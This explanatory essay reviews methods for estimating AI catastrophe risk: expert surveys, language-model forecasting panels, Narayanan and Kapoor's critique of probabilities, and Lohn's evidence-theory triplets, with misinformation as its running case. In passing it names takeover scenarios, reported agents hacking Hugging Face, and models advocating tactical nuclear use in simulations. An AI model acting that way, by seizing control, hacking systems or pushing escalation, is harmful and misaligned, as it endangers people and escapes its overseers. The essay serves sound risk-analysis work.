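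The category is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers AI systems that *inadvertently* generate or spread falsehoods, such as a chatbot that gets a medical fact wrong. Deliberate propaganda belongs to another category, disinformation and influence, which also includes surveillance and censorship. The closest match to the misinformation scenario is "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods lead people to see only what fits their beliefs, weakening social cohesion and political processes.

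Saeri and colleagues plot the business-as-usual probabilities for these two categories in a chart but do not state them in the main text. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Neither category was among the five, so both averages lay between 5% and 10%. When all 272 participants named the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) ranked above disinformation.

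### One level for many kinds of disaster

All these percentages depend on what "catastrophic" means. The survey defined each level of harm in ten areas, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
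| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

In a fourth area, toxic or malicious content, the top level ranges from "societal breakdown" to "global breakdown of truth and trust", with civil wars and an inability to discern facts as examples. According to MIT FutureTech, experts were to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level any of those harms reached.

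Some of these thresholds differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, a small fraction of 1% of the world economy, and a country could lose that much while its elections stayed fair. But if AI-made misinformation turned Italy into an autocracy, that would count as only "severe" in the democracy column. The 12.8% figure therefore includes expensive fraud that leaves democracy intact, but does not necessarily include the outcome in the five-country question.

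The experts' comments suggest that this affected their answers. One participant, writing about false information, pointed out that scams already cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and that a single viral post about a trade deficit could lead to tariffs worth trillions. This person doubted that anyone could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years. Another, writing about loss of consensus reality, cited political violence, the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID-19. A third, more sceptical, argued that people already know little and absorb misinformation from television, which limits how much AI can add.

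Two of these comments include harms that have many causes besides AI. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a risk, without instructions to subtract what would have happened anyway. One participant, rating a different risk (unequal performance across groups), asked whether the harm was absolute or relative to a world without AI. Some experts may have estimated absolute harm and others the difference from a world without AI, so the average does not measure the probability of harm attributable to AI.

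Hickman's supporters could fairly reply that readers know about these problems because the study published its definitions and the experts' reasons. If the panel had said only that false information was "a serious concern", nobody could have discovered that some members were thinking about scams. But a reader who takes the 12.8% as the chance of democratic collapse will still be badly misled, and the remedy is to ask a better question.

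### The study's own warnings

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say the definitions at each level may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion fits neither of the top two levels. They also suspect that people find it easier to picture catastrophic security failures than gradual social change. If so, the survey might understate diffuse risks relative to sudden ones.

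Other limitations could have raised the estimates. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. Participants rated the risks they had chosen to study, which may be the ones that worry them most. The researchers selected them for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting accuracy, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

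Saeri and colleagues say that the panel's figures were "broadly consistent" with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a weak check on a figure of 12.8%, because an estimate of 1.3% would also pass it, and a government might respond quite differently to the two. Saeri and colleagues also point out that definitions varied, with a threshold of 1 million deaths in their study and 800 million in a forecasting tournament.

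They specifically warn readers not to combine the 24 risks into a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. The experts never estimated that, and the outcomes are probably correlated. The temptation is easy to understand. If each risk had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all were independent, the probability of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

So a reader could turn 24 fairly low estimates of 5% each into a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But if the same events would cause all 24 catastrophes, that chance would still be 5%. The experts' estimates varied, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. The highest average for a single risk was 12% with pragmatic mitigations and 21.5% under business as usual. How much higher the combined probability is depends on how closely the risks are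 linked, which the survey did not measure.

Independence is particularly implausible for the information risks. If voters in many countries stopped believing election results after years of chatbot errors, personalised falsehoods and foreign propaganda, experts could classify the outcome as false information, as loss of consensus reality and as disinformation, and the calculation would count one disaster three times. Saeri and colleagues mention this overlap, citing disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions as an example of linked risks that their categories separate.

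### Dividing the risk between scenarios

The earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) avoided adding up overlapping risks by asking experts to divide a fixed total probability among several scenarios. It asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied, to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each scenario was to have been responsible.

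The survey had five named scenarios and a category for everything else. In one scenario, a single hostile AI system takes over the world. In another, many systems seek influence and then fail disastrously. The other three were AI systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some control over the future, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Misinformation-driven polarisation had no category of its own. A respondent who feared it might have chosen "other", or perhaps war if she expected polarisation to lead to one.

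The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%, but respondents disagreed strongly. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random.

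Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advise treating the results only as an indication of which scenarios researchers find plausible. They also acknowledge that the scenarios were not clearly separate. A reader pointed out that the starting assumption was ambiguous too, since an "AI catastrophe" could include a nuclear war that a helpful AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. And because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened, the survey doesn't measure how likely one is. If a respondent assigned 10% of the total to misinformation, the implied risk of a misinformation catastrophe would be 0.1% for someone who puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 1%, and 3% for someone who puts it at 30%.

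The share for "other" was large, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. Later surveys that list only well-known dangers may therefore leave out what some experts consider most likely.

### Panels of language models

Delphi studies are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study typically takes three to four months and may involve experts who charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. By the time a panel on misinformation reported, the AI tools it had considered might be out of date, and there would rarely be money to bring the experts back.

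Lorenz and Fritz therefore replaced the people with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They instructed a model to play five experts with different backgrounds. Each "expert" reads the evidence and gives an estimate with reasons, a model acting as mediator writes an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Researchers can repeat the exercise whenever new evidence appears, or remove one piece of evidence to see how much the estimate depends on it.

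Many quantities in risk assessment have no known value, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on some that do. They used three published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity work. They hid one agent's score, showed a panel the other scores and descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked it to estimate the missing score. For the two leading commercial models they tested, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

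The estimates also depended on relevant evidence. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

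These results are impressive, but they come from filling gaps in tables of similar cases. To estimate the effect of misinformation on democracy, the panel would have no table of countries that had been through 20 years of cheap AI-made falsehoods. On one benchmark, its estimates were furthest off for agents that outperformed every agent it had seen, where it had to extrapolate. Forecasting an unprecedented social decline would require a much larger extrapolation of the same kind.

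Lorenz and Fritz also compared their language-model panels with human experts in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The estimates agreed on most quantities and differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where both kinds of panel were least certain. This agreement would be more reassuring if the panels were independent, but language models learn from human experts' reports and papers. If most of that literature overestimated the effect of fabricated news, both panels would probably overestimate it too. Five characters simulated by one model may share even more errors than five people do.

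A study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, produced a more promising result for diffuse risks. The model panels disagreed systematically with the human experts on one question. The panels' written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and they gave consistent estimates once the researchers clarified it. Someone planning a human study of the misinformation scenario could use the same method to test twenty definitions of "loss of consensus reality" in an afternoon and discard any that the simulated experts interpret in different ways.

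When a question has no known answer, such tests can show that an estimate is bad but not that it is good. Suppose one panel raises its probability of democratic breakdown from 5% to 8% after reading about a new disinformation campaign, and another raises its own from 20% to 32%. Both panels moved in the right direction and by the same proportion, but the second panel's estimate is still four times the first's.

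## The case that such numbers should not guide policy

If one panel puts the chance of democratic breakdown at 8% and another puts it at 32%, a minister has to decide which, if either, to use. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell her to use neither until someone can justify one of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people often trust estimates of AI risk just because they are numbers.

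Some critics object only to using the numbers in public policy, and don't mind if researchers produce them or companies rely on them. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to past cases (induction), by reasoning from a theory of how the event comes about (deduction), or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI. Democratic breakdown has happened many times, so forecasters have past cases to point to, and the argument may not apply to it.

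### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match to past cases. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is much less like anything on record. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

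Democratic breakdown is easier to estimate than the Greek case, but the choice of reference class still matters a great deal. Suppose the estimated risk per country per year is 1% based on one class of past democracies, and 0.1% based on a narrower class of rich, old democracies. If the risks are independent, the chance that democracy breaks down in at least one of the five countries within ten years is 39% with the first figure and 5% with the second.

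An eightfold range is too wide for an insurer to set prices, but it is much narrower than the range for extinction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, high estimates of extinction risk from AI experts and low ones from superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. Past cases can therefore support a rough probability of breakdown from all causes, but not a rough estimate of AI's share of it.

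### A theory of the event

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes says the chance of catching him on a particular night is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out everything about the thief's plan except which bust contains the jewel.

Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts are the one real extinction risk for which a similar calculation is possible. Scientists can infer the frequency of large impacts from that of small ones, and they can use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable physics for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as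 many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people could control the AI.

A simple model can also mislead people about how the parts of a disaster are related. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses models in which several layers of protection guard against an AI catastrophe. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, even someone with no idea how strong they are should give disaster a higher probability than they might at first. For example, if four layers each have a 50% chance of failing and disaster requires all four to fail, its probability is about 6% if the layers are independent but 50% if they always fail together.

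The misinformation scenario has the same problem. Courts, newspapers and election officials all protect a democracy, but a public that has stopped trusting one may well stop trusting the others. Nobody has a theory that turns a given loss of trust into a probability of breakdown, and people, unlike asteroids, may change their behaviour in response to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies almost as strongly here as it does to extinction.

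### A forecaster's judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a probability based on neither past cases nor a theory is only a guess, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on judgement must still be drawing on one or the other, even if she can't explain how, and her judgement can't make up for the lack of both.

People may trust a probability estimate because of who gives it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that this figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The article complains that few journalists asked where such claims came from.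 Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers say they have no special expertise in AI, urges people to examine the assumptions behind a number and the steps that would lead to catastrophe.

A good track record would be a better reason to trust someone, but only if it involved similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a brilliant election forecaster predicted an alien landing without evidence, nobody should believe the prediction. A good record of predicting V-Dem scores would be a much stronger reason to trust someone's answer to the five-country question, though it has the same limits as Cooke's test questions.

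Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence. They praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for doing so, and say that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report the average of researchers' numbers. The 12.8% estimate for false information falls in between. Saeri and colleagues published definitions and many of the experts' comments, but no official could tell from these why the average was 12.8% and not 4%.

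### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A gambler can act on a tipster's unexplained odds because he risks only his own money, but a government can force other people to comply. If officials want to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, they have to justify this to the people who would have benefited. An expert estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is a weak justification if the experts can't explain how they arrived at it.

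This part of the argument doesn't depend on the risk being extinction, and it may be even stronger for misinformation, because the obvious restrictions are on speech. If a government ordered platforms to delete all AI-generated political videos, a satirist could reasonably ask what harm her video had done. Funding paper ballots or local reporters restricts freedom only slightly, through taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when they inform lower-stakes policies like these.

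They developed the distinction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, in May 2026. An intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, if it has more of these features:

- It restricts people because of harms that someone expects but nobody has yet demonstrated.
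- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

An emergency ban on image generators, meant to prevent a future collapse of trust, would have all three. A law against faking a candidate's voice to tell voters the wrong election date would have none of them, because political operatives have already used faked voices to mislead voters and the law would punish only the deceivers. Similarly, according to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI safety laws still allows for laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

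Narayanan and Kapoor argue against risk probabilities again in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, but they take gradual harms seriously. They list the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and democratic backsliding among the dangers that matter far more than AI catastrophes if AI develops like earlier technologies. They think these dangers are unlikely to be existential but still "extremely serious".

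In the same essay, they call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative, because it clearly could happen, but the risk of an AI destroying humanity while pursuing a badly specified goal is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes that speculative risks can be separated from other risks. The misinformation scenario is also hard to classify, because democratic breakdown is plainly possible, but AI's contribution to it could be zero, and research might show that.

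Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is the main problem in political misinformation. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from December 2024 about 78 election deepfakes, titled "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem". In September 2026 the list still described the 2024 essay on probabilities as "foundational". That month they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a response to cases such as hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

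### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could tell which forecasters exaggerate rare dangers, even if many forecasters built up long track records. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

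Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters and ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F, the better one, to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They estimate about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

However, they assume that F and G forecast *different* events, so G might score better because fewer surprising things happened among his events. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99% of events where the true probability is at least 1%, and most of the luck cancels out.

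The number of forecasts needed is approximately:

Forecasts = 2.7 × variance ÷ gap²

The gap is F's average advantage over G per question, and the variance measures how much the difference between their scores varies by chance. The 2.7 comes from the 95% requirement. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap is 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025. The variance is about 0.5 when F and G answer different questions, but about 0.000025 when they answer the same ones, which divides the number of forecasts needed by about 20,000.

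They would need even fewer if every question concerned a rare event. If all the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the gap and the variance would both be about 0.0025. The figures below are a recalculation from Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions and do not appear in their essay:

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
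| Same events, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The first row is higher than their published figure for the logarithmic rule because they gave only an order of magnitude and left out constant factors. The last row is approximate because only about five of the thousand events would happen, and the formula is less accurate with so few.

An evaluator can assess G's forecasts of rare events without comparing them with F's. If G gives each of 1,000 events a 1% chance, he implies that about ten will happen, but on average only five do. One such result could be bad luck, but it would be a reason for suspicion.

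Evaluators could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration, but it would be difficult. Smaller probabilities require many more questions. To show that someone says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in a million, an evaluator would need about 30,000 questions on which nothing happened. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and they make other mistakes that would obscure this one. Nobody can collect results for extinction, so an evaluator would have to assume that a forecaster who is accurate about rare strikes or bankruptcies is also accurate about extinction.

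Forecasts of democratic breakdown are much easier to check. A forecaster who gave a yearly probability for each of V-Dem's 87 democracies would make 1,000 forecasts in less than 12 years. Some of those countries have a yearly risk above 1%, which would make the test less sensitive to this bias, and breakdowns may cluster because several countries face the same crisis. But the test would probably still detect a forecaster who consistently doubled the risk. It couldn't show whether she was right if she claimed that AI had caused a third of the breakdowns.

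### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of AI risk are probably inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief can easily lead them to think AI could end it. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They add that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about existential risks. People who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

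Saeri and colleagues' panel may have had a similar bias, since its members rated risks they had chosen to study. A panel with many employees of AI companies could be biased the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for deciding whether to pass a law, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. Estimates for gradual harms may even be too low if, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, people find slow change hard to picture.

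Their argument from scoring rules is weaker. They infer that an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic rule penalises a mistaken 0% infinitely but an unnecessary 1% hardly at all. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Her best expected score comes from reporting the average, 0.37%. This is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because she should expect three or four out of 1,000 such events to happen. Reporting the top of her range, 1%, would give her a worse expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that scoring rules reward the average, though they think the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief".

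Anchoring could do more damage when organisers use Karger and colleagues' method of having forecasters predict another group's answers. Once a tournament has published its median, the easiest way for forecasters to win is to start from that number and adjust it slightly. Later estimates would agree more closely without anyone having learned anything. Anchoring would preserve an estimate that was too low or too high, so it explains why an inflated estimate might last but not why it was inflated. An official who sees a second panel give about 13% for false information should therefore ask whether its members had seen the first panel's 12.8%.

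None of this shows whether the bias exists or how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The difference fits their account, but it would also appear if the experts knew something the superforecasters did not.

### What refusing a number leaves undecided

The main reply is that officials' decisions imply judgments about probability even when they don't state any. Suppose a minister thinks a democratic breakdown would be 50 times as bad as a proposed restriction on political videos. If she cares only about the consequences, she should accept the restriction when it lowers the probability of breakdown by more than 2 percentage points. If she rejects it, she is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that.

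In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman asks Narayanan and Kapoor to quantify their own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks, "by how much?" They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asks, "what range?" Narayanan and Kapoor have also used a number in an argument themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. Their reply shows why people find numbers useful in an argument, though that limit isn't their own estimate of the risk.

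Narayanan and Kapoor give their best answer in *AI as Normal Technology*. A minister's decision reveals an implicit probability only if she decides by weighing expected costs and benefits. She might believe that the restriction would lower the risk by 3 points and still reject it, because she thinks the state has no right to silence people on such weak evidence. Similarly, a jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor add that both the direction and the size of many policies' effects are uncertain, so even a precise probability of catastrophe wouldn't settle the choice.

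They therefore recommend policies that people with different values can accept and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. One of their examples is support for a free press, which would strengthen a democracy whether AI-made misinformation proved disastrous or trivial. People who disagree about the probability could still agree on that policy.

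This answer works well for choosing between a speech ban and a press subsidy. It helps less in deciding how large the subsidy should be, since the same money could pay for hospitals, and it does not cover policies that help in one future and do harm in another. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage the open release of AI models. They expect this to make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if they think the future in which AI is a normal technology is likely enough to justify the danger in the other.

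## The case for reporting ignorance separately from probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert who answers "weak" to both is mostly guessing, and officials should know that before they act on the probability.

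The method comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications of the theory in medicine, defence, finance and climate change, but Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply it to AI risk.

### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn introduces the method with a six-sided die. Someone is about to roll it but has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Her uncertainty about which side will land face up comes from randomness, while her uncertainty about what the three hidden sides show comes from ignorance. She could remove the ignorance by turning the die over, but she still wouldn't know how it would land.

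Three questions about the roll sound alike but have different answers:

- **How strong is the evidence for a star?** One side in six definitely has a star, so her *Belief* is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Could a star come up?** Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that might. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, or 67%.
- **How likely is a star?** One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the *probability* is 1/3, or 33%.

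If she then looked at the other three sides and found exactly one more star, the probability would still be 1/3. But Belief and Plausibility would both become 1/3, because she would have seen every side. Someone who heard only the probability couldn't tell whether she had seen three sides or six.

Lohn thinks uncertainty can come mostly from randomness for risks such as cyber intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, but comes mostly from ignorance for AI catastrophes. In one set of simulated crises, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but nobody knows how far real leaders would follow such advice. The misinformation scenario involves both randomness and ignorance, because forecasters know roughly how often democracies break down but not how much AI adds to the risk.

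### Confidence triplets

Lohn describes an expert's view with a "triplet" of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The last formula leaves out ignorance. Using it amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would split in the same proportion as the evidence the expert already has, just as the person with the die assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

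Lohn applies the formulas to the sceptical and concerned groups that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together to discuss existential catastrophe. He uses probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, close to the figures given earlier, and shows that the two groups could still hold exactly the same Belief:

| Group | Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
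| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these triplets, both groups would agree that there is very little evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics would think there was good evidence against one, while the concerned group would see almost none. They could argue for weeks about how an AI might seize power without discussing their real disagreement, which would be about the sceptics' reasons for feeling safe.

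Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked them for a second number, so their triplets can't be calculated.

The example also depends heavily on Lohn's formula for probability. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, describes several ways to convert evidence into a single probability. One is the formula Lohn uses, and another, the "pignistic" conversion, divides ignorance equally between the possible outcomes:

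Probability = C + I ÷ 2

That formula converts the sceptics' triplet to 25% and the concerned group's to 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a twofold one. Philippe Smets, who developed the formula, claimed in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* that it was the only "rational" conversion.

Neither formula works well when an expert knows almost nothing. If she has very slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%. The equal split gives about 50%, as it would for any yes-or-no question on which she had no evidence. Officials should therefore ask to see the triplet, and be suspicious of any probability calculated from one with very high ignorance.

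### Combining two experts

Suppose Expert A is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and Expert B is 20% confident. An analyst who wants to combine their views first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If she takes them as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. She then multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's:

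| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

The conflict totals 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, she discards it and divides the two agreements by the remaining 0.71, so that they add up to 1 again. This gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042 for a catastrophe and 0.68 ÷ 0.71 = 0.958 against. Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 4.2%, because neither expert reported any ignorance.

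She uses Ron Yager's rule, which leaves the agreements unchanged and counts the conflict as ignorance. The combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

The answers differ because the rules handle disagreement differently. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule assumes that both experts are reliable. A catastrophe can't both happen and not happen, so she rules out the combinations in which the experts contradict each other. An analyst who uses Yager's rule takes the contradiction as a sign that the experts know less than they claim. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes Yager's rule as "epistemologically honest" because it doesn't change the evidence to remove the conflict.

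Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it treats the experts as independent sources and combines their strong evidence against a catastrophe into an even stronger case. If both have merely read the same papers, the analyst is counting the same evidence twice. Lohn suggests using logarithmic pooling in that situation, which works rather like an average and would give about 17% here.

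The analyst could instead take the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or decide that each expert is only 30% reliable. In the latter case she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves everything else to ignorance, which turns A's triplet into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B's into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The results for all three readings are:

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
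| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

In most of these cases, the analyst's reading of the experts matters much more than her choice of rule. She can get a Belief of 3% or 32% from the same 15% and 20%, which is a good reason to ask the experts what they meant.

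### A triplet for the misinformation scenario

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an expert puts a 10% probability on AI-made misinformation deepening polarisation enough to cause a democratic breakdown in one of the five countries by 2036. She says she has 20% of the information needed for this judgement. C and N must therefore add up to 0.2, and her 10% probability means C is a tenth of that sum, so her triplet is [0.02, 0.18, 0.80]. Her Belief is 2% and her Plausibility is 82%.

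A second expert also says 10%, but thinks he knows everything relevant. His triplet is [0.10, 0.90, 0].

A minister who heard only "10%" from both experts would think they agreed, and would not learn that the first expert's estimate could easily change while the second expert saw no point in further research. Suppose a study of how distrust spreads resolved a quarter of the first expert's ignorance. If all the new evidence pointed towards a breakdown, her triplet would become [0.22, 0.18, 0.60] and her probability would rise to 55%. If it all pointed the other way, her triplet would be [0.02, 0.38, 0.60] and her probability 5%. A minister who knew this might reasonably pay for the study before banning anything, or choose a reversible policy.

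The minister could also ask the first expert what the 0.18 is based on. If it is based mostly on the long stability of rich democracies, she might want to know whether that record still applies when anyone can fabricate a convincing video.

The expert's 80% is much harder to justify than the 3/6 in the die's triplet. A die has six sides, so someone who can't see three of them is missing exactly half the information. Nobody knows how much there is to learn about how a society loses trust, so the expert has to guess what share of it she is missing.

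### Ranges of probability

Experts can also express their ignorance by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach known as imprecise probability. Cuzzolin imagines a gambler facing ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. If she knew which wheel she would play, she could state the probability of each number. Since she doesn't, she can only give each number's lowest and highest probability across the ten wheels.

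For a yes-or-no question, a range can contain the same information as a triplet, with Belief as the lower end and Plausibility as the upper end. The first expert's range would be 2% to 82%, and the second's would be exactly 10%. Kyburg shows in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that sets of ordinary probabilities can represent everything that Shafer's theory can. But Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined estimates from conflicting experts.

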